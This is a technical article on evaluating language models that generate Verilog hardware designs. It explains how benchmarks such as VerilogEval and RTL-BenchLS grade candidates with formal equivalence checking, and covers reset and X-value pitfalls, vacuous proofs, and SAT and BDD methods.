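Many of the flaws are omissions of the kinds listed above. Some VerilogEval tasks required a register to start at 0 but didn't state this in their descriptions. Other descriptions didn't specify whether the reset was synchronous, so the models had to guess. In one task, a diagram numbered the input bits differently from the reference. In another, the testbench required a module named `TopModule`, but the description gave no name, and GPT-4o named its otherwise correct module `TopLevel`.

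These counts are minimums, because the search covered only tasks that every model failed. If one model guessed the missing detail, the flaw went unnoticed. An equivalence check on the same tasks would probably expose more gaps in the descriptions, because testbenches can't reveal omissions that their inputs don't exercise.

Correcting the flaws changed the tested models' scores only slightly. On the second version of VerilogEval, GPT-4o rose from 68.8% to 71.4% and Claude 3.7 from 76.3% to 76.9%. But the flaws matter more as scores approach the maximum. The 8 flawed tasks make up 5.1% of that benchmark. The Kolpona agents failed the same share of tasks when they reached 94.9% in November 2026, though these may have been different tasks.

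### Correcting a specification before grading

The same research group reviewed the specifications for RTL-BenchLS before admitting a task. AI agents checked each specification against the RTL for contradictions and missing requirements, such as port widths, reset behaviour and corner cases. Every revision went through a separate review, and people made the final decision. Wang and colleagues removed any specification they couldn't settle. The latest version of the benchmark, from December 2026, draws on about 10,000 collected modules but has only 705 tasks in which a model writes a module from a supplied specification.

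An equivalence check can do part of this review. In *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model described an existing design in words, without using Verilog, and then rebuilt the design from the description alone. EQY compared the result with the original. If they differed, the model received the counterexample and revised the description, up to twice.

One design was a counter from 0 to 999 with a synchronous reset. The first description made the reset asynchronous, so the rebuilt counter cleared immediately. In the counterexample, the original counter was at 10 and the rebuilt one at 0. The model traced the difference to the reset and corrected the description, and the second rebuilt counter passed.

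Chang and colleagues then tested the finished descriptions. They had GPT-5 Codex, which was not used in the loop, rebuild each design from its description, and ran the result through a testbench. With descriptions that DeepSeek-V3.1 had written in a single attempt, 86.5% of the VerilogEval designs passed. This rose to 90.8% when DeepSeek-V3.1 received only the pass/fail result of each check in the loop, and to 94.0% when it also received the counterexamples. Gains on RTLLM were less consistent. The pass rate for DeepSeek-V3.1's descriptions rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, while the rate for one of the Qwen models didn't improve.

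A rebuilt design may be wrong even when the description is right, so SpecLoop repeats the rebuilding step before attributing the error to the description. It also asks the model to decide whether the description was wrong, ambiguous or misread. The rebuilding step never receives the counterexample, which would reveal how the original behaves and let the model succeed with a poor description.

### Round-trip tasks

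RTL-BenchLS uses the same idea to grade language models. In a round-trip task, the model describes a design and then, in a fresh session with only the description, writes the design again. If D is the original design, A the description and f the language model, the task for a whole module is:

A = f(D), D′ = f(A), score = F(D′, D)

F is 1 if a formal tool proves the rebuilt design D′ equivalent to D, and 0 otherwise. A script rejects any description that contains hardware code, since the model could otherwise copy the original. Wang and colleagues also limit a module's description to the length of its code, and a project's description to half the length of its code. A description that breaks either rule scores 0.

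A round-trip task uses the original design as the reference, so it needs neither a human-written specification nor a testbench. Any design that the formal tool can handle is suitable. RTL-BenchLS has 9,696 round-trip tasks for generating modules, almost 14 times as many as the version with supplied specifications.

Round-trip tasks also change what a mismatch means. If a supplied specification leaves out the reset style, any resulting mismatch is the benchmark's fault, but if the model leaves it out of its own description, the fault is the model's and a low score is fair. However, the score doesn't show whether the model described the design badly or rebuilt it badly.

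The benchmark pairs each of the two kinds of input with both single modules and complete projects. For each combination, the model must generate a design, complete one with a missing part, or find and repair errors. The table shows scores in per cent for three of the eight models. The score for project generation is the share of testbenches or formal checks passed, because complete successes are rare.

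| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplied specification or issue report** | | | |
| Module: generate | 74.2 | 54.6 | 46.4 |
| Module: complete | 53.3 | 67.2 | 30.6 |
| Module: debug | 63.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Project: generate | 20.8 | 21.7 | 14.4 |
| Project: complete | 37.5 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| Project: debug | 34.5 | 37.6 | 28.2 |
| **Round trip** | | | |
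| Module: generate | 44.0 | 39.9 | 33.0 |
| Module: complete | 29.1 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Module: debug | 74.1 | 70.6 | 57.8 |
| Project: generate | 27.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Project: complete | 26.2 | 18.8 | 18.9 |
| Project: debug | 32.5 | 36.2 | 22.9 |

These aren't the newest models. Wang and colleagues themselves used the later GPT-6.1 Sol to judge some of the results.

The two halves of the table use different designs, which may explain part of the gap between them. The gap remains when the designs are the same. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on VerilogEval with the original specifications and 64.1% in the round trip. CodeV-R1, a model trained specifically to write Verilog, fell from 68.8% to 0.2%. Debugging modules is an exception to the general pattern, probably because the faulty code still contains most of the design, so the description has to supply much less.

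A single missing detail often causes a failure. One design computes a 16-bit checksum by combining bits at positions 0, 5 and 12. GPT-4o described these only as "certain bits", and its rebuilt design failed. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all three positions and succeeded. Another task masked the overflow logic of an 8-bit circuit that adds and subtracts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated it as ordinary signed overflow and wrote a familiar formula that gives the wrong result for subtraction.

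Program code can describe a module more precisely than prose. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet rebuilt 52.1% of modules from descriptions written as Python programs and 39.5% from diagram-based descriptions of similar length. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4, which rebuilt 49.7% from Python and 46.1% from diagrams. Qwen 3.5 rebuilt 0.7% from Python but 28.3% from C, so the best format depends on the model.

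### When the reference is wrong

A complete specification doesn't help if the reference contains a mistake. If the specification describes what the designer intended, a correct candidate will fail the equivalence check. If the specification comes from the faulty code, as in VeriThoughts or a round-trip task, a candidate can match the reference and reproduce the mistake.

*VeriThoughts* contains what looks like a case of the first kind. The task is to compute the logical exclusive-or of two four-bit numbers, which should be 1 if exactly one of them is true. Verilog's logical operators treat any non-zero number as true, so the answer for inputs 0001 and 0010 should be 0. DeepSeek-R1's code returns 0. The reference returns 1 because part of its formula compares the numbers bit by bit and finds no position where both have a 1. The error appears to be in the reference, although Yubeaton and colleagues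 present this as an example of wrong generated code.

Designs that engineers trust and use also contain errors. RTL-BenchLS includes one such error from Ibex, an open-source processor core. A formula in its memory protection had a bound that was too high by 1, and the developers corrected it after someone reported the problem. If a grader had used the earlier version as the reference, a candidate with the correct bound would have failed. Wang and colleagues use the corrected version as the reference and ask the model to make the repair.

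The best of the eight models scored 12.0% on repairing reported faults in real projects, compared with 67.5% on deliberately inserted errors. Real faults may be harder to repair, but some of the rejected repairs may also be acceptable solutions that differ from the developers' choice. An issue report usually describes a symptom, and two repairs can both remove it while behaving differently elsewhere.

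If every model fails a task, that is a reason to check the reference as well as the description. RTL-BenchMT changes only the description, and its rules allow a revision to alter the required function slightly to match the testbench. This makes the grading consistent, but if the testbench or the reference was wrong, the revised description now specifies the wrong behaviour.

### When the reference is public

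A public reference may be in a language model's training data, which makes the task easier and can also hide gaps in the specification. For example, if the specification doesn't state whether the reset is synchronous, a model that has memorised the reference can still reproduce the right reset, while a model that hasn't can match it only by chance.

In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used two methods to look for signs of memorisation. The first samples 50 answers to the same question and treats very similar answers as suspicious. The second examines the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, since a memorised text should contain few improbable words. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both methods flagged at least 97% of the tasks in VerilogEval and RTLLM. For Llama 2, the first method flagged 18% of the VerilogEval tasks and the second flagged 68%.

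The high figures are weak evidence of memorisation, because many of these modules are so simple that a competent model will write them the same way every time. Comparing the benchmarks' reference solutions with training data is more direct. *VeriContaminated* reports that the training data for two early Verilog models, RTLCoder and VeriGen, contained designs very similar to those solutions.

Another test is to reword the question without changing its meaning. In RTL-BenchMT, rewording lowered the score of CodeV, a model specialised in Verilog, by 9.6 points, while GPT-4o's fell only a little. Wang and colleagues reworded each module specification in RTL-BenchLS once, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 1.3 points. A large drop suggests that a model depends on familiar wording. Even when the drop is small, the model may have memorised the reference, which stays the same, and might recall it from either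 version.

Keeping the reference private, as NVIDIA does for CVDP, avoids this problem as long as nobody leaks it. Young, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the reference instead. Their system, *LiveVerilogEval*, uses a language model to suggest changes to an existing design, applies one, and treats the altered design as the new reference. A model then writes questions that describe it. To validate a question, the system gives it to a model, with the original design and the change as extra help, and uses Yosys to compare the answers with the new reference. This produced 73 new questions from 23 designs in VerilogEval and RTLLM.

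To check the method, Young and colleagues graded DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to VerilogEval with both Yosys and the original testbenches. The two agreed 93.6% of the time. Designs that passed only the equivalence check mostly differed in how registers were initialised. Those that passed only the testbench often failed on an edge case that the testbench missed.

The models' answers resembled the new references less than they resembled the old ones, which the team takes as a sign that the old references had leaked. But the new designs are deliberately unusual, so even a model that had memorised nothing would be less likely to reproduce their text.

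The scores aren't clear evidence of memorisation either. GPT-5 scored 93.3% on the 15 original VerilogEval problems and 72.6% on the questions derived from them, but its score rose from 50.0% on the 8 original RTLLM problems to 60.8% on their derived questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 37.5% to 66.7% on the RTLLM group. With so few original problems, one success or failure changes a score by 7 to 13 points. The selection also favours easier questions, because the benchmark includes only those that a model had solved.

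Altered designs also need a more precise specification. When a task asks for an ordinary counter, a model can often fill a gap in the description with the conventional choice and match the reference. If the reference deliberately departs from convention, the specification has to state the departure exactly, because the conventional choice will produce a different design.

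## Making the two designs comparable

Before an equivalence checker can compare two Verilog files, the grader has to pair their inputs and outputs, choose the registers' initial values and decide which inputs are legal. A mistake in any of these can make the checker reject a correct candidate or accept a faulty one. False acceptances are usually harder to notice than false rejections, because they don't make good designs fail.

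### Files and parameters

The checker first reads each file and builds a circuit from it. YosysHQ's *Reference for .eqy file format* describes EQY's configuration file, which has one script for the reference and another for the candidate. Each script needs care because one file can describe several circuits. In YosysHQ's NERV processor example, a flag in the command that read the second file turned on the shifter bug. Without the flag, EQY would have checked a shifter without the bug.

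A formal tool may also be unable to read valid code, so the grader rejects a correct design. To check a netlist against its RTL, Engelhardt first had to replace several components that Yosys doesn't support. But often the code itself is faulty. In *VeriLadder*, Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026) ran Yosys on 26,076 designs from RTLCoder, a data set generated by GPT-3.5, and 28% failed to synthesise.

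Parameters cause the opposite error, in which an incorrect design passes. The register `dffrle_s` from VeriThoughts has an adjustable width, `SIZE`, with a default of 1. A proof at the default covers only one-bit registers, so a candidate that stored just the lowest bit of its input would pass. The grader has to set the same value in both designs and, if the design is specified to work at any width, repeat the check at several widths. For a video controller in RTL-BenchLS, for example, Wang and colleagues specify the reset level and the address width of the buffers that hold lines of pixels.

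### Ports

The Yosys command that builds a miter requires both modules to have the same interface. A candidate whose output is named `cnt` instead of `count` therefore fails, even if its logic is correct. *VeriLadder* includes a circuit with four one-bit inputs whose description specifies an output of 1 when "the input is a multiple of 3". A language model rebuilt it five times from the description, and all five versions failed because their port names differed.

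Rajabi and colleagues then supplied the exact port list, but all five rebuilt versions failed again because of a functional difference that the naming errors had hidden. The rebuilt versions treated the four input bits as one binary number, while the original code added them. For the input 1100, the rebuilt versions returned 1 because 12 is a multiple of 3, and the original returned 0 because 1 + 1 is not.

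The simplest remedy, as in VeriThoughts, is to put the interface in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) recommends collecting the module name, each port's direction and width, the clock domain and the reset polarity before prompting a model.

Repairing a mismatch automatically is riskier. If a subtractor's inputs have the wrong names, a script may connect them in the wrong order and reject a correct design. If a candidate for the decade counter has a three-bit `count`, a script that compares only the three bits both designs share will accept a counter that can't output 8 or 9.

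Signedness affects the arithmetic inside the module. With 8-bit inputs of 255 and 1, a circuit that averages unsigned numbers returns 128. If the ports are signed, the same bits represent −1 and 1, and the average is 0. The checker compares only the output bits and will report the difference, but the correct answer depends on the specification.

### Clock and reset

Yosys can also identify the clock and the reset. For each design in *VeriLadder*, it extracted the active clock edge, the reset's type and active level, and the reset value of each output that comes straight from a register. A grader can extract these facts from both designs and compare them before attempting a proof.

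Most set-ups then reset both designs at the start. Yosys's `fminit` command gives a signal a fixed series of values and repeats the last one for the rest of the run. The series 1, 0 resets the decade counter only once. If all registers also started at 0, the checker would prove the reset-priority and enable-priority counters from the previous section equal, because the only reset would happen when `count` is already 0. Ending the series with `z`, which leaves the bit free, allows later resets and exposes the difference.

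The same series is worse for a reset that is active at 0. It turns the reset off for the first step and then holds both designs in reset for the rest of the run, so nearly any candidate with the right reset values will pass.

Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in NotSoTiny. Their script assumes both designs start from comparable reset states, and it may treat different reset styles or polarities as equivalent if the designs later behave alike.

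### Undefined values in simulation and synthesis

Some registers have no reset and contain X until the design first writes to them. Designers also assign X deliberately, usually for inputs that should never occur. *X-Propagation Woes* points out that the SystemVerilog standard defines X as an unknown value, while synthesis treats it as a "don't care", a bit that the tool may set to 0 or 1 to simplify the circuit.

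Turpin (2003), in *The Dangers of Living with an X*, gives an example from experience at the chip designer ARM. In simplified form, it is:

```verilog
assign o1 = i1 ? i2 : 1'bx;

always @(*)
  if (o1) o2 = 1'b0;
  else    o2 = i2;
```

When `i1` is 0 and `i2` is 1, `o1` is X. A Verilog simulator takes the `else` branch when the condition of an `if` is X, so `o2` becomes 1. A synthesis tool can simplify the first line to `o1 = i2`. Then `o1` is 1 for the same inputs, and `o2` is 0 for every input, though `o2` switched between 0 and 1 in simulation.

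Engineers call this X-optimism, because the simulator shows a definite 0 or 1 where the hardware could produce either. In *I'm Still In Love With My X*, Sutherland tabulates the outputs of a similar circuit with an unknown select signal. For six of the eight combinations of the other inputs, the chip could return either value, but simulation showed only one.

Simulators can also be too pessimistic. The expression `a & ~a` is 0 whether `a` is 0 or 1, but a simulator returns X if `a` is X. *A Paradigm Shift in Verification Methodology* (Ashar, 2016) shows a register that simulation can set to 0 in the original design but not in the synthesised netlist, because synthesis rearranged the logic in front of it.

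Formal tools usually check both 0 and 1 for an X instead of following the simulator's rules. A candidate can therefore pass the equivalence check but fail a testbench whose expected outputs come from simulating the same reference. If the reference is Turpin's circuit and the candidate is its simplified version, the expected value of `o2` would be 1, but the candidate would output 0.

### Three policies for X

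The grader has to decide what the checker should do when the reference produces X. Suppose the reference stores a bit whenever `load` is 1 and has no reset, and the candidate stores the opposite bit and inverts it on the way out:

```verilog
// Reference
always @(posedge clk)
  if (load) q <= d;

// Candidate
always @(posedge clk)
  if (load) n <= ~d;
assign q = ~n;
```

Both outputs are unknown until the first load and equal afterwards, so the candidate is correct. The first row of the table shows the verdict on it under three policies. In the other rows, both designs use the reference's code, but one has a starting value of 0.

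| Reference before the first load | Candidate before the first load | X allows any value | X must match X | All registers start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown, stored inverted | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Unknown | 0 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 0 | Unknown | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Starting every register at 0 gives the wrong verdict in the first row, because `q` is 0 in the reference and 1 in the candidate. It is also unfair to some state machines, such as a candidate that represents four states with four bits, exactly one of which should be 1, because the check starts it in a state that doesn't exist. In the third row, the policy accepts a candidate that lacks a required starting value. Yubeaton and colleagues used this policy for VeriThoughts, so some of its labels may be wrong in either direction.

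Turpin recommends first checking that X matches X. If two designs fail this check but pass the looser one, Turpin accepts the pass only with a proof that the X values that cause the difference can never occur. This is sensible when an engineer has rewritten a design and wants to preserve every detail. Requiring X to match X is usually too strict for grading, because it rejects a candidate that returns 0 where the reference returns X.

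EQY lets X in the reference match any value. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* describes the result as a one-way relation in which, for the same inputs, every output sequence of the candidate must be compatible with one that the reference could produce. EQY instead replaces X in the candidate with a value that the solver can choose, so the candidate must be right whichever value is chosen.

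Some checkers have allowed an X in either design to match any value in the other. Turpin found that this was the default in 2003 in Conformal, which Verplex sold at the time. With that setting, a candidate that assigned X to all its outputs would match every reference.

Even the one-way policy can be too lenient. EQY evaluates the reference with three values, much as a simulator does. If the reference outputs `a & ~a` and `a` is a register with no starting value, the result can be X, and EQY could then accept a candidate that always outputs 1. Turning off three-valued analysis isn't a good solution because EQY may then fail to prove equivalent designs equal, according to YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies*.

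For most grading, the best policy is to reset both designs first, ignore the outputs until the reset has finished, and then allow the generated design any value where the reference still produces X. Yosys has an option to skip the first few steps of a comparison. If the specification fixes a design's outputs before the reset, however, the check has to begin at the first step.

### Asynchronous resets and several clocks

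A proof normally advances one clock cycle at a time, but an asynchronous reset can act between clock edges. Two Yosys commands handle this, and YosysHQ's *Formal verification* lists the assumptions behind each.

The command `async2sync` replaces the asynchronous reset with ordinary logic that behaves the same way, provided that the reset signal changes in step with the clock. A reset pulse that begins and ends between two clock edges doesn't exist in this model. Consider a candidate that imitates an asynchronous reset by hiding the stored value:

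```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) r <= 1'b0;
  else     r <= d;
assign q = rst ? 1'b0 : r;
```

After `async2sync`, the candidate is equivalent to a register with a true asynchronous reset. In hardware, a short reset pulse clears that register until the next clock edge, but the candidate's output returns to its old value as soon as the pulse ends. The check would therefore accept a faulty design, unless something else in the chip guarantees that the reset changes only with the clock.

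The command `clk2fflogic` makes the clock an ordinary signal that can change at each step of the proof. A register takes a new value when its clock has risen since the previous step. The solver can place a reset pulse between two clock edges and find the difference. It can also let two clocks tick in any order, which is why YosysHQ recommends the command for designs with several clocks.

The proof then needs more steps. A clock has to fall before it can rise again, so each cycle takes at least two steps. The VeriThoughts script uses `clk2fflogic` with 50 steps, which cover only about 25 clock cycles.

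Both commands also assume that when a reset ends exactly at a clock edge, the register keeps its reset value for the next cycle, whatever its data input is. A real register might behave differently, and neither model would capture that.

A faster option in Yosys puts every register on one clock, but it doesn't check that the design has only one. If the design has two clocks and a candidate uses the wrong one, this option can hide the error.

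None of these models covers the electrical problems of passing signals between clocks. A register whose input changes too close to its clock edge may settle at either 0 or 1. Logic between two clock domains can also produce a brief false pulse that the receiving register captures. Ashar treats these as problems for specialised tools, and an equivalence proof doesn't rule them out.

### Memories and submodules

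Yosys can turn a memory into individual registers, as it did with NERV's register file. This is exact but takes more computation as memories grow, since a memory of 1,024 words of 32 bits becomes 32,768 one-bit registers. Under the RTL-BenchLS specification for the video controller, a design may not assume anything about the memory's starting contents. If the check initially fills the memory with zeros, it can accept a candidate that reads a word before writing it.

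When a submodule is too complex or its code is missing, the grader can treat it as a black box, with known ports and unknown contents. Yosys can replace the outputs of a black box with values that the solver chooses freely. If the solver chooses them separately for each design, even identical designs will appear to differ. Giving both designs the same values solves this, but the check must then also compare the inputs that the two designs send to the box. Otherwise, a candidate could send the wrong numbers to a multiplier and still receive the right product.

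Yubeaton and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each submodule separately. As a result, a correct candidate fails if it divides the work among its submodules differently.

### Which inputs are legal

Designers often assume that a circuit will never receive certain inputs. Turpin describes a circuit with four select lines, only one of which should be 1 at a time. The RTL gives priority to the first active line. A simpler version combines the values for all active lines with a bitwise OR. If the first and last lines are both 1, the RTL returns the binary value 10 and the simpler version returns 11.

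An equivalence check accepts the simpler version only under the assumption that just one line is active, whether or not the surrounding chip guarantees this. In a design at ARM, more than one line could be active, and a formal proof exposed the problem before the design shipped. A grader should therefore take each assumption from the specification or prove that the surrounding design guarantees it.

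The solver also has to apply the design's assumptions. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* describes an option for the Yosys induction command that does this. If a grader forgets this option, correct candidates will fail on illegal inputs. Yosys can also ignore every case that involves division by zero. This is reasonable if a divider's specification leaves the result undefined, but if the specification requires an error signal, the check will not catch a candidate that lacks one.

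### Testing the set-up itself

The first test is to compare the reference with itself. If the checker can't prove two copies of the same file equal, its failure to prove a candidate equal is little evidence that the candidate differs. This filter cut NotSoTiny from 3,062 tasks to 1,114.

Ghorab and colleagues don't report why the other 64% failed. Registers without a reset are a likely cause, because the two copies can start with different values. Other modules may have used features the script couldn't handle or needed a proof it couldn't find. These problems are probably more common in complex modules, so the remaining tasks may be easier than Tiny Tapeout modules in general. The scores apply only to modules that one general script can handle.

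Other collections lose a far smaller share of their designs. In *VeriLadder*, 14,385 of 15,656 designs passed both this test and a check that Yosys could extract their ports, clocks and resets. GPT-3.5 had written those designs from short instructions, and they had already passed synthesis, whereas NotSoTiny's modules come from complete projects. A grader who wants a representative sample of complete projects should adjust the set-up for the designs that fail, or at least report how they differ from the rest.

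The self-check compares two copies of the same file, and their identical structure and names make the proof unusually easy. Passing it therefore doesn't show that the set-up is fair to candidate designs. Comparing the reference with its own synthesised netlist is a harder test of whether the checker rejects correct designs.

A set-up that accepts every design also passes the self-check, so the grader needs some designs that should fail, such as the mutants that RTL-BenchLS requires its formal scripts to reject. Yosys can generate mutants automatically, but some mutants have the same outputs as the original, and a checker should accept those.

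It helps to choose mutants that test particular parts of the set-up. A changed reset value shows whether the check ever applies the reset, and an inverted output bit shows whether it compares that bit. *VeriLadder* supplies 8,397 such variants. Each differs from its original in one behaviour, such as the reset value of a counter, and comes with a counterexample that a working check should be able to reproduce.

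### Passes with nothing to prove

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds because there was nothing to check. Contradictory assumptions are one cause. If one line of the set-up holds `rst` at 1 and another holds it at 0, no input satisfies both, so the solver finds no counterexample and every candidate passes. To catch this, the grader can run the solver to find any run that satisfies the assumptions, without requiring the outputs to differ. Yosys can also test whether each output bit can take both values, 0 and 1, under the assumptions.

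A reference design may have no defined behaviour to compare against. One RTLCoder design is supposed to delay a signal by four clock ticks, but its clock isn't connected to any input, so the register never updates and the output is always undefined. If the check lets an undefined output (X) match any value, every candidate with the right ports will pass. Rajabi and colleagues found that 11.8% of the RTLCoder designs synthesised to a circuit with no gates or registers. In 42% of those, at least one output was undefined or had nothing driving it. They excluded all the empty circuits before the equivalence checks.

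Partly empty references are harder to notice. Of the 14,385 remaining designs, 14.8% had output bits that never changed, such as an error flag that could never become 1. A candidate can match such a bit with a constant, so a proof of equivalence for that bit is weak evidence that the model understood the task.

The script may also compare too few outputs or misread the result. *LLM-FSM* (2026), a benchmark of state machines, accepts a pair of designs if Yosys finishes without reporting a mismatch. The risk is small in this benchmark because the same program generates both designs with identical ports. With candidates from a language model, the same rule could pass a run in which the script had paired no outputs. One Yosys option reports an error when a proof fails but not when the proof times out, so a script that looks only for errors will count the timeout as a pass. Requiring an explicit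 proof for every output of the reference is safer.

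## Proving that two pieces of combinational logic are equal

With the set-up in place, the checker can attempt the proof itself. Combinational logic is the simplest case, because the checker can ignore time.

### From two circuits to one formula

The checker first builds a circuit called a miter, in which both designs share their inputs. It feeds each pair of matching outputs into an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which returns 1 if its inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results into a single signal. The designs are equal exactly when no input can set this signal to 1.

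SAT solvers usually take a list of clauses as input. A clause joins variables, some possibly negated, with OR, and the solver looks for values that make every clause true. To translate the miter, the checker gives each wire a variable and each gate a few clauses that are all true only when the gate's output is correct for its inputs. In the table, ¬ means NOT, ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ⊕ means XOR.

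| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| g = x ∧ y | (¬g ∨ x), (¬g ∨ y), (g ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) |
| d = p ⊕ q | (¬d ∨ p ∨ q), (¬d ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q), (d ∨ ¬p ∨ q), (d ∨ p ∨ ¬q) |

The first two AND clauses prevent g from being 1 when x or y is 0, and the third prevents it from being 0 when both are 1. Each XOR clause rules out one of the four wrong combinations of d, p and q. *A framework for good SAT translations* (2014) uses the same four clauses to encode an XOR.

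A final clause requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, those of the input variables are a counterexample. The number of clauses grows with the number of gates, not with the number of possible inputs.

In Yosys, one command builds the miter and another runs the solver. The Yosys page *Symbolic model checking* compares a small design with a version in which Yosys has replaced some operations with other circuitry. The formula has 945 variables and 2,505 clauses, and the solver proves the two versions equal. Another example on the page searches for a bug in a data-transfer module, using a formula with 159,344 variables and 442,126 clauses.

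### A selector with an extra term

A selector returns `b` if `a` is 1 and `c` if `a` is 0. Suppose two candidates each add a term to it:

```verilog
// Reference
assign f = (a & b) | (~a & c);

// Candidate 1
assign g = (a & b) | (~a & c) | (b & c);

// Candidate 2
assign h = (a & b) | (~a & c) | (b & ~c);
```

Candidate 1 is correct. Its extra term matters only when `b` and `c` are both 1, and then the selector returns 1 whichever input it selects. Designers sometimes add this term to prevent a brief false pulse at the output when `a` changes.

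If every gate has two inputs, the miter for candidate 1 becomes a formula with 12 variables and 29 clauses. Proving equivalence doesn't require checking all eight input combinations. Candidate 1 contains both terms of the reference, so the two can differ only if the reference returns 0 and `b & c` is 1. Both terms of the reference are then 0, which gives the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬b) and (a ∨ ¬c). Since `a` can't be both 0 and 1, these clauses together imply (¬b ∨ ¬c). This contradicts `b & c` being 1, so no counterexample exists.

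For candidate 2, the same reasoning starts with `b` = 1 and `c` = 0. The reference's second term is then already 0, and its first term is 0 only if `a` is 0. Setting `a` to 0 causes no contradiction this time, so with `a` = 0, `b` = 1 and `c` = 0, the reference returns 0 and candidate 2 returns 1. The two agree on the other seven inputs.

The step that removed `a` from the two clauses is called resolution. In a larger formula, the solver also has to guess whether a variable is 0 or 1 and work out the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. Each new clause follows from earlier ones by resolution, so if the search finishes without finding a solution, the resolution steps prove that none exists.

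### Binary decision diagrams

Before about 2000, equivalence checkers relied heavily on another method, binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart for computing one output. Each node tests one input and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at 0 or 1. All paths test the inputs in the same order, and the tool merges identical parts and removes tests that make no difference. For a given order, every function then has exactly one diagram, so two circuits are equal if their diagrams are identical. The selector and candidate 1 both produce a diagram with three tests.

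The order of the inputs can greatly affect the diagram's size. Feng and Abraham illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ ∨ x₃x₄ ∨ x₅x₆ ∨ x₇x₈, where x₁x₂ means x₁ ∧ x₂. If the diagram tests the two inputs of each pair one after the other, it has 10 nodes, including the two end points. If it tests x₁, x₃, x₅ and x₇ first, it has 32, because it needs a separate path for each combination of those four until it tests their partners. With 20 pairs, the good order needs 42 nodes and the bad one about 2.1 million.

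Finding the best variable order is a hard problem, and for multiplication every order gives a BDD that grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. SAT solvers became the main method because they need much less memory on large circuits, according to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Many tools still use BDDs alongside SAT solvers for small pieces of logic.

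### Merging equal signals

A checker rarely gives the solver the whole miter at once. It first converts both designs into an and-inverter graph, in which every gate is a two-input AND and any connection may invert its signal. An OR, for example, becomes an AND with inverted inputs and an inverted output. Because every gate is the same type, the checker can easily recognise two gates with the same inputs, and it merges them.

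In the selector example, this merges the whole reference with the first two terms of candidate 1. Only the extra term and the final OR remain separate, and the formula shrinks to 9 variables and 20 clauses.

Synthesis tools restructure logic, so two signals can be equal even though different gates compute them. SAT sweeping finds these signals:

1. The checker simulates the miter on random inputs and groups the internal signals that had the same value every time.
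2. Starting near the inputs, it asks the SAT solver to prove that two signals in a group are equal.
3. If the proof succeeds, the checker merges the two signals. If the solver finds a counterexample, the checker simulates that input too, which separates the pair and may split other groups.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches the outputs.

A miter with 10,000 internal signals has about 50 million possible pairs, but *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023) explains that the solver needs to check only pairs that simulation has put in the same group. Working from the inputs towards the outputs also shortens the proofs, because each merge gives the next pair more logic in common.

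A wrong guess slows the check but can't produce a false proof. For example, a circuit that detects whether two 32-bit numbers are equal returns 1 for only about one random pair in 4 billion, so in simulation it looks like a constant 0. The SAT solver then finds a pair of equal numbers, and the checker doesn't merge the signal with the constant. The merging program could still have a bug. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) addresses this with a sweeping program proven to preserve the function of every output.

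### Pairing the registers

LEC reduces a sequential design to a combinational problem by cutting it at the registers. For each pair of corresponding registers, the stored value becomes an extra input that both designs share, and the next value becomes an extra output to compare. If the paired registers start with equal values, and equal values always lead to equal outputs and equal next values, the designs agree on every clock tick.

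For the decade counter, the two designs share six input bits: `rst`, `en` and the four bits of `count`. The faulty candidate, which compares `count` with 10 instead of 9, fails when `rst` is 0, `en` is 1 and `count` is 9, because its next value is 10 and the reference's is 0. A testbench needs ten enabled ticks after a reset to reach this error, but LEC finds it in one step because it can start from any stored value.

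This works well after synthesis, which leaves most registers in place. *MEC* (2023) checks the step that maps logic onto the lookup tables of an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. That step doesn't alter the registers, so a combinational check is enough. Feng and Abraham describe cases in which the engineer has to help, such as when the netlist stores a value inverted or keeps two copies of one register. Retiming, which moves logic across registers, is harder to handle. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) gives an example of a retimed design whose existing signals don't provide enough matches for a proof.

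The state bits of a candidate written from scratch may not pair one-to-one with those of the reference. For example, if the reference stores one of four states in two bits and the candidate uses four bits, the grader needs a sequential proof. *NoTB* (2026) compares designs that language models wrote independently, so it uses sequential equivalence checking for every pair of designs. In NotSoTiny, Ghorab and colleagues try a combinational pass in Yosys before the induction.

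Pairing can also reject a correct candidate whose registers do match. Suppose a candidate for the decade counter tests `count >= 9` instead of `count == 9`. After a reset, both versions count from 0 to 9 and never reach 10. But LEC also checks a stored value of 10, where the reference's next value is 11 and the candidate's is 0, so it reports a difference. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that normally treats registers as free inputs but switches to a sequential check if a rewrite is correct only for values the registers can reach.

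### Why multiplication is hard

Even when the registers of two designs match, the logic between them can be hard to compare. Differently built adders are usually easy to compare, because the carry into each bit position is the same function of the inputs however the circuit computes it. Two adders that both compute these carries therefore have equal internal signals, which sweeping can merge.

Differently designed multipliers have fewer signals in common. A 32-bit multiplier combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other, which gives 1,024 one-bit products, and then adds them. One design may add the products row by row and another in a tree. Their intermediate sums then cover different groups of products, so sweeping finds few equal signals to merge.

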